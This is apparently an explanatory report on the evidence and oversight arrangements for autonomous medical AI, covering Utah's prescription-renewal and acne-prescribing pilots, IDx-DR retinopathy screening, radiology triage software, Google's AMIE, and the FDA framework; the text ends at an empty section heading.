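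The first phase was originally to cover 250 patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that each group of medicines must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can advance. This change is sensible because 250 correct renewals of allergy tablets would not show whether blood thinners were being renewed correctly, though 250 may not be enough to find a rare, serious error.

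In July 2026 physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to an Associated Press story that KSL carried, and the company expected to move to automatic renewals soon. In late October the state's published answers still listed the second phase as needing its office's approval. The twelve months were also due to end that month, and any extension needed a new decision.

### What the first five months showed

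The state published early results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the remaining 9% they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They thought 31% of the escalations were overcautious.

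| Per 1,000 requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65 wanted more information |
| Software escalated (280) | 193 | 87 thought it overcautious |

The 87 unnecessary escalations wasted time, but the 65 recommended renewals matter more for supervision because they would have gone straight to the pharmacy without prior review. In the third phase, a physician who sampled 5% to 10% of renewals would see three to seven of those 65.

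A request for a blood test doesn't mean the prescription was dangerous, and most of the 65 patients would probably have come to no harm. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that the disagreements so far ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. However, outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses.

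The state also told its medical board that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, according to slides titled *State of Utah's Healthcare AI*. If that is correct, part of the 9% is ordinary disagreement between doctors. But this is limited reassurance, because the reviewers judged each case from information the software had gathered. If the software never asked about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, two physicians could agree with it and with each other and still be wrong. Reviewers who see the recommendation first may also lean towards it, as the readers of mammograms did.

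Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has since begun an independent evaluation. Before launch, the company's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its software suggested the same treatment as clinicians in 99.2% of cases. That study involved people with new complaints and didn't test whether the software can detect when an old prescription has become unsafe.

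### The access case and the physicians' objections

Supporters argue that the software's questions may be more thorough than what patients would otherwise get, because clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical contact with the patient, according to Doctronic's proposal to the state. All but five of Utah's counties have areas with too few primary care physicians. A patient who can't get an appointment may run out of medication, and going without a blood-pressure drug or an inhaler has its own dangers.

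Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a fee of $4 per renewal, compared with the $39 Doctronic charges for a video visit. Adam Oskowitz, the physician who co-founded the company, called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but no published evidence supports this claim.

Utah's medical board learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. They objected to treating renewals as routine, because clinicians often use them to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their history or situation has often changed. He also pointed out that Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, which can become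 dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer.

Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave a more ordinary example to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. A patient who comes for a renewal mentions a headache or a rash, and the clinician works out whether the drug is causing it. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) made a similar case to the state in May, adding that laboratory work may be overdue. The software does ask about new symptoms, so the objection depends on whether patients tell a chatbot the same things they would tell a clinician, and whether the chatbot identifies which answers matter.

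The state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal. That's a good answer about the first phase, but the board was also worried about the later phases, in which the physician checks renewals afterward or not at all.

Each side has accused the other of acting for money, but these accusations don't help decide whether a blood thinner needs a physician's approval. The board warned in its letter against letting "AI or other financial motivations" override the duty to patients. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes such programmes, attributes the opposition mainly to doctors' economic fears.

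However, the cost of physician review creates pressure to reduce supervision. Suppose a physician costs $150 an hour and takes two minutes to review a renewal. For every 1,000 requests, reviewing the 720 recommended renewals would take 24 hours and cost $3,600. If the company received $4 per request, that would leave $400 before anyone handled the 280 escalated cases. Reviewing a 10% sample of the renewals would cost $360. At $4 per request, the company can make money only if physicians stop reviewing most renewals, so a regulator should expect arguments for that regardless of the safety data.

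The physicians' strongest argument is that the software has less information than a doctor, which matters even if it reasons as well as one. A practice that renews a prescription without seeing the patient usually has her record, including test results and hospital letters. Doctronic has the pharmacy database and whatever the patient remembers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record, and the state's slides to the board list better record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

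The strongest reply is that some access is better than none, but after three months the state had no robust evidence of benefit, only anecdotes about round-the-clock service and help in several languages. It had scheduled most of the measurements for later phases. Until those are done, nobody knows how many of the pilot's patients would otherwise have gone without their medicine rather than getting it with a telephone call.

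### First prescriptions for acne

On 5 October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. The first allows Nolla Health's app to issue first prescriptions for acne, the second allows August AI to renew existing prescriptions, and the third is for planning pelvic-floor exercises. A first prescription is a bigger step than a renewal because no clinician has already diagnosed the patient or chosen the drug.

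Nolla's app scores acne severity from photographs of the face taken at five angles, then uses the score and the patient's medical history to select one of eight creams and gels. The pilot covers adults with mild to moderate acne who are not pregnant or breastfeeding. It excludes all tablets, including isotretinoin, which can cause serious birth defects.

| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, first acne prescriptions |
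|---|---|---|
| Review before the pharmacy gets it | First 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines | First 100 patients, by two physicians |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Long-term sample | 5% to 10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Test for moving on | Agreement with physicians, with no minimum in the 2025 agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stop" |

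A hard stop is a condition, such as pregnancy, that must always send the patient to a physician. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla must meet both tests before physicians can reduce their supervision. If agreement means the same thing in both pilots, Doctronic's 91% would fail Nolla's test, even though Nolla's drugs are far less dangerous. The standard for blood thinners should be at least as strict as the one for acne cream.

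Nolla must also tell the state about adverse events within 24 hours, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. If one is severe, the whole pilot returns to physician review of every prescription. The company met with the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The app costs about $5 a month and a custom-mixed medicine about $50, compared with $150 to $300 for a typical dermatologist visit.

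The most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The patient can see these and stop using the cream, so she can supervise this part of the treatment fairly well. She is less able to notice a wrong diagnosis, since rosacea and some infections can look like acne. Zaid Fadul, Nolla's medical adviser, told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that patients check in weekly and that those who don't improve move to a clinician. This should eventually catch many wrong diagnoses. He also argued that dermatologists who see less acne have more time for melanoma. That's probably true overall, though a dermatologist treating acne can also notice a suspicious mole that the patient didn't ask about.

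John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objects that AI practising on its own should meet the high standards that apply to human doctors, and he doubts that it can. The standard in the agreement seems high enough to start with for eight creams with reversible side effects. The case for that standard would be much weaker for birth control pills, which the company says it is exploring, because they can cause blood clots that patients cannot see.

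### Which renewals could skip prior review

Software can renew a prescription without prior review if it has the facts that would show the renewal to be wrong, and if a later check would still come in time to prevent harm. The harm of waiting also matters, since withholding a needed drug can hurt the patient. The results of these tests differ widely among the medicines on Doctronic's original list.

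| Medicine | What could make renewal unsafe | Reasonable arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Vitamin D, cetirizine for allergies | Very little at ordinary doses | Automatic, with monthly sampling |
| Lisinopril for blood pressure, metformin for diabetes, levothyroxine for the thyroid | A change that shows up in blood tests, or pregnancy for lisinopril | Automatic if a recent normal result is on file, with review within a week |
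| Albuterol inhaler for asthma | Worsening asthma, which frequent requests may reveal | One inhaler at once, with a physician reviewing the same day |
| Glipizide, glimepiride | Poor appetite, weight loss or failing kidneys, which can lead to severe lows | Physician first |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban (blood thinners) | Bleeding, failing kidneys or a newly added drug | Physician first, within a day |
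| Prednisone, ketorolac tablets | The original prescriber meant a short course | Physician first |

These are starting points that pharmacists and specialists would refine. Ketorolac is a simple case, because its label limits the tablets to five days and the pilot's shortest renewal is 30. (The list doesn't give a dosage form for ketorolac, so it may mean eye drops.)

Physician review before each renewal adds little for a 50-year-old man who has taken the same dose of lisinopril for four years and had normal kidney and potassium results three months ago. If the software renews the drug wrongly, a weekly review finds the error within seven days, and the clinic might need two more to reach him. His potassium would usually take longer than that to become dangerous unless he had fallen ill or started another drug, and the software can ask about both. If he had no recent result, the software should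 send him for a blood test, and a physician could approve a 30-day supply so that he doesn't run out while waiting.

A 74-year-old woman who takes apixaban to prevent a stroke is a harder case. If she has developed an ulcer, she could bleed badly within days, so a weekly review may come too late. If the software refuses the renewal and she stops taking the drug abruptly, her risk of stroke rises. She needs a physician's decision within a day and, if her tablets are about to run out, a few days' supply while she waits. The pilot doesn't allow such a short supply because renewals must be for 30, 60 or 90 days.

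Prior review protects her only if the physician learns something that isn't in the software's data. She may be taking ibuprofen for a sore knee, which makes bleeding more likely, and if she bought it without a prescription, the pharmacy database won't show it. A physician who spends two minutes approving the software's summary will miss the ibuprofen if the summary omits it. A telephone call to ask about painkillers, black stools and recent falls would take longer and might prevent the bleed.

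## Deciding when a machine may report a diagnosis without a physician

Software that reads an image works directly from the evidence, whereas renewal software depends on what the patient remembers to mention. The maker of image-reading software can also test it beforehand on images that experts have graded. This is partly why regulators have allowed some autonomous diagnosis.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, as the first autonomous diagnostic system in any field of medicine. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Staff in a family doctor's office photograph both eyes, and the software gives a result while the patient is still there. The FDA classifies it as a prescription device, so a clinician orders the test, but no eye specialist reviews the photographs.

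### Six choices, as IDx-DR settled them

The system tested in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) was designed to answer a narrow question: does this patient have more than mild retinopathy? In the mildest stage, tiny bulges appear in the retina's blood vessels. Anything worse, or swelling near the centre of the retina, counts as a yes. The paper explains that this threshold matches American guidance, under which people below it need another check in a year and people above it need a specialist. Each answer therefore leads to one action. A system that judged whether an eye was healthy would be much harder to test, because it could be wrong about any of dozens of diseases.

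The FDA's authorisation covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial supporting it also excluded people with lasting vision loss, blurred vision or floaters. A clinic that uses the camera therefore has to ask about symptoms first and send anyone who has them straight to an eye doctor.

The clinic also needs a rule for poor images. In IDx-DR, a separate algorithm checks focus, exposure and whether the photograph shows the right part of the retina. If three attempts fail, staff widen the pupils with eye drops and try up to three more times. If those also fail, the software reports that the images are insufficient, and the safe course is to refer the patient, as with a positive result.

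The software's operating threshold determines how strong the signs of disease must be before it reports a positive result. A lower threshold finds more disease but also refers more healthy people to a specialist. IDx, the maker, fixed the threshold before the trial, with targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. It makes sense to set the higher target for sensitivity, because the specialist sees only the patients who are referred and so can correct false alarms but not missed cases.

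According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software returns an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to rescreen in 12 months. A referral after a positive result can lead to treatment only if the patient can get an appointment and keeps it.

Finally, the clinic needs a plan for diseases the software wasn't built to detect. In the trial, experts noticed an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 people. The software flagged five, presumably for other reasons, and cleared six. It also cleared 13 of 26 people who had deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about 2 of the trial's 819 fully analysed participants may have had glaucoma and gone without a referral. These numbers are small, but a patient with glaucoma who hears that her eye test was clear may skip an examination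 that would have found it. The clinic should tell each patient which disease it tested for and when she still needs a full eye examination.

### The 2018 trial

Ten American primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes in 2017. The practices' own staff, who had no experience of photographing eyes, took the photographs after four hours of training. IDx, which Abràmoff had founded, paid for the trial, so an outside firm locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the trial ended.

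The reference standard was unusually demanding. Certified photographers took wide-angle stereo photographs that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images, and a scan that measured the retina's thickness. Three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote, without seeing the software's results. This method can reveal disease that lies outside the software's images. In an earlier laboratory test, where experts graded the same images as the software, an almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97%.

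In the trial, the software found 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. After the planned statistical adjustments, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%). Both exceeded their targets, but the interval for sensitivity extends below the 85% target. The formal statistical test was easier to pass because it only required showing that sensitivity was above 75%.

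Nearly all of the 25 people the device missed had moderate disease. It missed one of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and 4 of the 51 whose photographs or thickness scan showed it. It flagged all 16 people with fragile new vessels, for whom a year's delay would be most dangerous, but with so few cases its true sensitivity for that group could still be only about 80%.

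The software couldn't use the images of 33 (4%) of the 852 people whom the reading centre had graded. Ten of the 33 had more than mild disease. If a clinic sent all 33 home as normal, sensitivity would fall from 87% to 83%. Referring all 33 would catch all ten. Among the 73 people without a complete set of results, 48% had a cloudy lens or one that graders couldn't assess, compared with 10% of everyone else. Cloudy lenses become more common with age, so a clinic with many older patients should expect more failures.

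### What happens to 1,000 patients

Suppose that a clinic gets usable photographs from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have more than mild retinopathy. With a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%, the results are:

| | Has the disease | Doesn't have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software refers | 87 | 81 | 168 |
| Software clears | 13 | 819 | 832 |

Almost half of the referred patients don't need a specialist, so they make an unnecessary trip and go through some needless worry. At the trial's rate of failed images, the clinic would have photographed about 1,040 people to get these 1,000 results, and it would also refer the 40 or so whose images failed.

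Of the 832 patients the software clears, 13 (1 in 64) have the disease. If the severity of misses matched the trial's, about one patient in every 2,000 tested would go home with sight-threatening disease that an expert could have seen on a good photograph. The other missed patients have moderate disease and would usually be safe until the next year's test, if they come back for it. But that test may well miss the disease again, because whatever hid it the first time, such as its position near the edge of the retina, may still be there. If the software's errors were independent from year to year, it would miss only about two of the 13 again.

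### Results outside the trial

Later studies of IDx-DR gave very different results. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compared it with a rival product and with graders in Poland and India. IDx-DR detected referable disease in 141 of the 142 patients who had it, but it classified 332 of the 758 patients as having it, which implies a specificity of about 69%. It also rejected the images of 84 other patients, almost 10% of those who entered the study.

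A Dutch study tested the IDx-DR software on people with type 2 diabetes and converted three specialists' grades using two scales. The review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that the software's sensitivity was 91% on EURODIAB, a European research scale, and 68% on the international clinical scale (ICDR). The software and patients were the same, but the scales use different cutoffs between mild and referable disease.

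The table applies each study's figures to the same 1,000 patients.

| Source of the figures | Correctly referred | Missed | Wrongly referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| American trial | 87 | 13 | 81 |
| Comparison with the rival product | 99 | 1 | 279 |
| Dutch study, EURODIAB scale | 91 | 9 | 144 |
| Dutch study, ICDR scale | 68 | 32 | 126 |

Populations, cameras and software versions may also have differed, so this comparison is not a ranking. But it does show that a clinic can't simply rely on the sensitivity given in a brochure. The clinic has to check that the study's definition of disease matches the one its own specialists use for referrals, and find out how many healthy people they are willing to see.

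*Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compared the software with an ophthalmologist's examination. Among patients with usable images, the software had a sensitivity of 94.4% and a specificity of 90.5% for severe retinopathy. Every accuracy figure in the study fell when the researchers included patients whose images were missing or impossible to analyse.

The camera is also part of the test. IDx-DR's maker has developed a successor for a handheld camera, which makes screening cheaper and easier to bring to patients. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* explains that this camera takes one image per eye instead of two, with less contrast and a smaller view of the retina. The company was right to run a new study at eight primary care sites instead of relying on the 2018 results.

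According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker of the original system reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of one of its competitors, AEYE-DS, in over 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for AEYE-DS's maker.

### Chest X-rays, tuberculosis and skin lesions

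Software that reports only normal chest X-rays removes the radiologist from the cases that seem easiest. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification for this in 2022. It issues the report when it rates an X-ray as very likely to be normal, and a radiologist reads all the others.

Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on stored X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The software flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%), whereas radiologists had identified 72.3% in their original reports. But it flagged most of the normal X-rays too, clearing only 120 of 429, so it would have saved radiologists about 8% of their reading. It would also have wrongly reported ten abnormal X-rays as normal, about 1 in 13 of its "normal" reports. Only one of the ten had a critical finding.

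These errors are harder to judge than those of IDx-DR because "normal" is a much wider claim than "no more than mild retinopathy". It rules out pneumonia, cancer, a collapsed lung, a broken rib and a misplaced tube, which differ in how soon they cause harm if missed.

In the United States, companies are working on an earlier step, software that drafts reports for radiologists. Aidoc (2026) announced that the FDA had granted a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but doesn't permit sale, to First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports for a radiologist's final approval. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces the same status for another program that drafts reports. With such software, the radiologist is still responsible for reading the image, though she could start approving drafts without looking at it.

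Software is allowed more independence in tuberculosis screening than in American hospitals, for good reason. In 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) accepted that software could replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 or over. The recommendation was conditional and based on low-certainty evidence. But many countries with a lot of tuberculosis have very few radiologists, and the software doesn't make the final diagnosis. Anyone it flags gives a sputum sample for a laboratory test, which corrects most false alarms.

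Qin and colleagues (2021) compared five such programs with radiologists on the X-rays of 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. All five were more accurate than the radiologists. A clinic using them could have halved the number of sputum tests and still found more than 90% of the cases. The right threshold depends on how many sputum tests a programme can afford. Someone also has to decide what happens to a patient whose X-ray shows a tumour instead of tuberculosis.

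In Britain's National Health Service (NHS), software called DERM, made by Skin Analytics, assesses skin lesions in people whom family doctors have urgently referred for possible cancer. Staff photograph the lesion through a magnifying lens attached to a phone. If DERM classifies the lesion as benign, a hospital can discharge the patient without a dermatologist looking at the photograph. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS, recommended DERM for three years while researchers gather more evidence, including on people with black or brown skin. NICE thought DERM could roughly halve the number of these patients who need to see a dermatologist.

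The company reports that more than 99% of the lesions DERM clears are not melanoma. But if 2% of referred lesions are melanomas, a hospital that discharged everyone without an examination would be right 98% of the time, so the share of melanomas that DERM detects is a better guide. DERM also assesses only the photographed lesion, while a dermatologist may notice a worse one on the patient's back.

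### Breast screening with fewer readers

European breast screening normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI, the large Swedish trial mentioned earlier, tested whether software could decide which scans need both. According to Lund University, the software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them would read it. Most women's scans no longer had a second reading, but at least one radiologist still read every scan.

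*AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports that the software cut radiologists' reading work by 44% in a randomised trial of 105,934 women. Against a baseline of two readings per scan, that is about 1.1 readings per woman.

The higher detection rate described earlier isn't necessarily a benefit, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore examined interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. These are a better measure of what screening missed. HealthDay reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and epocrates reports a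 specificity of 98.5% for both groups.

Kohli describes the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial aimed to find out whether the new arrangement was worse, and there is good evidence that it wasn't. The radiologists also had the software's marks, so the results don't support dropping the second reader without providing them.

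*Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Vara, a Berlin company, has since received European approval for software that clears plainly normal mammograms without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist reads each of the others. Leibig and colleagues simulated a similar division of cases, but this approval is for live screening. Vara says that any rollout depends on national guidelines and each country's readiness, so approval doesn't mean that many women are being screened this way yet.

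Vara's main evidence is PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women in the German programme. Dr. Web's *Erkennt KI Brustkrebs besser als zwei Ärzte?* reports that radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who didn't, and that the software classified 59.4% of mammograms as normal. PRAIM wasn't randomised, and radiologists still read the mammograms that the software called normal, so the study offers only indirect evidence about what happens when nobody reads them.

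To compensate, Vara added a monitoring system, ATMON, which sets the threshold at each site, tracks changes in the X-ray equipment and in daily performance, and returns the site to full human reading if the signals go outside their limits. This is a well-designed fallback for when a scanner has been replaced or miscalibrated, but it can't detect a cancer that the software missed in an individual woman on a normal day. Her cancer may not appear for two years, so the most important measure of error is available only long after the daily signals.

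| Arrangement | Human step removed | Who still checks | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR for retinopathy | Specialist's reading of every photograph | Specialist examines referred patients | In use in the United States |
| Normal-only chest X-rays | Radiologist's reading of X-rays the software clears | Radiologist reads the rest | Certified in Europe since 2022 |
| Tuberculosis screening | Human reading of the screening X-ray | Laboratory tests sputum from flagged patients | Accepted by the WHO since 2021 |
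| DERM for skin lesions | Dermatologist's look at lesions the software calls benign | Dermatologist assesses the rest | Conditional NICE recommendation |
| MASAI | Second radiologist's reading, for most scans | One radiologist reads every scan | Trial results published |
| Vara's autonomous triage | Every radiologist's reading of clearly normal scans | At least one radiologist reads the rest | Certified in Europe in September 2026 |

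### Reviewing a machine's consultation afterwards

Software that interviews patients has the same weakness as Utah's renewal software, because a physician who later reviews the case learns only what the software asked about.

Google's AMIE, a system built on a large language model, interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version called g-AMIE that leaves the decision to a physician. g-AMIE takes the patient's history while a second program screens every message and removes individual medical advice. g-AMIE then writes a note with possible diagnoses, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A physician who has not interviewed the patient later reads the note and the transcript, makes any edits she wants, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up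 consultation.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario also went to an early-career physician and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, who had to follow the same rule against giving advice. The reviewing physicians didn't know who had conducted the interview.

| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
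| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Reviewer's edits didn't improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 80% | 83.3% |

Reviewing g-AMIE's work took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But independent physicians who rated the results judged that the reviewers' edits improved the list of possible diagnoses in four of the 60 g-AMIE cases and made it worse in 13. They also thought the reviewer had made the right decision in only half of the cases.

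This finding challenges the assumption that a physician's approval makes a machine's output safer. However, the reviewers were using an unfamiliar interface to review fictional patients, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians. They did not plant errors in g-AMIE's notes, so the study can't measure how often reviewers catch errors. One edit that protects a patient from a dangerous mistake could also outweigh several that slightly worsen a list.

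The questions g-AMIE did not ask are a bigger concern. It missed over a third of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, although it covered more of them (64.2%) than either group of clinicians (40.0% and 51.7%). A reviewer with the transcript can notice a missing question only if she thinks of it herself.

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with 100 adult patients at a Boston clinic. AMIE interviewed them up to five days before an urgent appointment and told them which diagnoses to discuss with their doctor. A physician watched every conversation live and could interrupt, and another clinician then saw the patient as usual, so the study added a supervisor to usual care without removing any clinician.

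The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, though the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3 in 100. They spoke up three times, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%.

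Independent physicians rated AMIE's diagnoses about as good as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cheaper. The clinicians' diagnoses weren't independent of AMIE's because the clinicians had received its transcript before the appointment, though 27% of those who answered the survey hadn't had a chance to read it. In 52 of the 98 cases analysed, the final diagnosis came from a clinician's judgment without a confirming test. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies, though two patients turned out to want help with one of these because the reason recorded for their visit was wrong.

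A randomised trial comparing conversational AI with standard practice could show more. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced one in February with Included Health, an American telemedicine company, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The American Hospital Association's *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (2026) was still describing the trial's aims in July, and Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* calls it ongoing. Until its results are published, no trial supports letting AMIE give a diagnosis without a physician.

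### Radiologists' objections and the price of review

In 2020 the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the FDA that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without stricter testing and monitoring. They were concerned that software that performs well in one hospital can perform worse in another, with different scanners and patients. The later IDx-DR results support this, and Vara's chief executive makes the same point in explaining why the company built ATMON.

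Radiologists also compare the image with earlier ones, read the patient's history and notice things outside the question on the request form. A radiologist checking a chest X-ray for pneumonia may see a small tumour. If software built to detect only pneumonia clears the X-ray, no radiologist will have the chance to notice the tumour, and a study of the software's accuracy for pneumonia would not record the miss.

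Supporters of autonomous reporting reply that waiting for a radiologist can also be harmful. Aidoc cites research that found the time to interpret outpatient scans in the United States more than doubled between 2014 and 2023. It adds that waiting for a CT report can lengthen an emergency patient's stay by up to 150 minutes. Aidoc sells a product to reduce these delays, but Vara also gives a shortage of radiologists as the reason for its product. For eye photographs, delay also makes referral harder. IDx-DR gives its result during the visit, when the doctor can book the referral, whereas a clinic that sends photographs away has to find the patient again.

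The value of review depends on how many errors there are to find. In the earlier example, a specialist who rechecked all 832 cleared eye photographs and found half of the missed cases would read about 128 photographs for each case she found. At a minute per photograph, this would take nearly 14 hours. If she also wrongly referred 3% of the healthy patients, she would add about 25 unnecessary appointments to find six or seven people, most of whom could safely have waited a year.

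In the Danish X-ray study, the software would have cleared 130 X-rays, ten of them abnormal. A radiologist who checked all 130 and found only half of the abnormal ones would still catch one error for every 26 X-rays read, and some of the patients with abnormal X-rays might need treatment the same day. The radiologists therefore have the better argument about hospital chest X-rays, but their argument is weaker for routine eye photographs, especially where no specialist is available to read them.

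### Specialist, generalist or no test at all

Whether a machine with 87% sensitivity is good enough also depends on what care the patient would get without it. If the patient would otherwise see a specialist soon, the machine should have to match the specialist. Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases identified by the same reference standard. If these results are typical, the software is better at this task, though it can't check for glaucoma or treat what it finds.

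In many places, the alternative to a machine's diagnosis is one from someone with less training than a specialist. *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening* reports that nurses, clinical officers and county ophthalmologists at two Kenyan hospitals found about 52% of the sight-threatening cases that a retina specialist identified. A machine that found 80% of those cases would be a poor substitute for the specialist but a large improvement for most of the hospitals' patients.

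For many people with diabetes, the alternative to an autonomous eye test is no test. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, agency official Malvina Eydelman said that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor each year, according to Retinal Physician. A test in the family doctor's office can reach these patients. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that in ACCESS, a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, every patient offered autonomous AI completed screening, compared with only 22% of the comparison group. But only 64% of those the software flagged then went to an eye specialist.

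Missed follow-up appointments can cancel the benefit. Suppose 100 of a practice's patients have retinopathy, and 50 of them see a specialist each year, who detects the disease in all 50. If the practice replaces these visits with the camera and photographs 90 of the 100, the software flags 78. If 64% of those keep their follow-up appointment, 50 reach a specialist, the same number as before.

The practice does much better if it offers the camera only to patients who skip their eye examinations. It might photograph 45 of the 50 with disease, flag 39 and get 25 to a specialist, in addition to the 50 who already see one. The figure of 25 could be optimistic, because people who avoid eye examinations may also avoid the referral. Before taking a photograph, staff could check the record for an eye examination in the past year. Patients who have had one should keep going to the specialist, and the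 others should leave with a result and, if it's positive, an appointment.

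## Checking what the law requires and who is liable

A clinic that wants to use the eye camera without a specialist must also check that the law allows it. In the United States, the FDA decides what a maker may sell and for what use, the states decide who may practise medicine, and insurers decide what they will pay for. Approval from one doesn't guarantee approval from another, so the clinic should first check the device's authorised use and any limits on who may operate it, then licensing and payment, and finally its own policy.

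### What the FDA has authorised

A doctor who uses IDx-DR to test a 19-year-old is using it off-label, because it is authorised only for patients aged 22 and older. Federal law usually allows this, since the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act protects a practitioner's choice to use a legally sold device for her own patient. The Act protects a practitioner's judgment, so it is a weak basis for a clinic to let the device test teenagers without anyone deciding case by case.

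Section 520(e) of the same Act lets the FDA restrict a device to prescription use, or add other conditions, if the device wouldn't otherwise be reasonably safe and effective. The FDA can require particular training or facilities only if it finds them necessary for safe use, and it can't bar someone from using a device just because they lack a specialist board's certificate. Sedasys had conditions of this kind. Most devices don't, so the label might not mention where the physician should be.

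For closed-loop devices, the main guidance is the FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). It recommends that manufacturers plan for lost or false sensor readings, provide a safe fallback, and test whether operators can tell what the device is doing and take over. The FDA wrote it for manufacturers, who don't have to follow it, and it doesn't set a supervision level for hospitals. But a hospital can ask the manufacturer for the results of the operator tests, which may be the closest available measure of how often operators catch device errors.

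### When decision-support software escapes regulation

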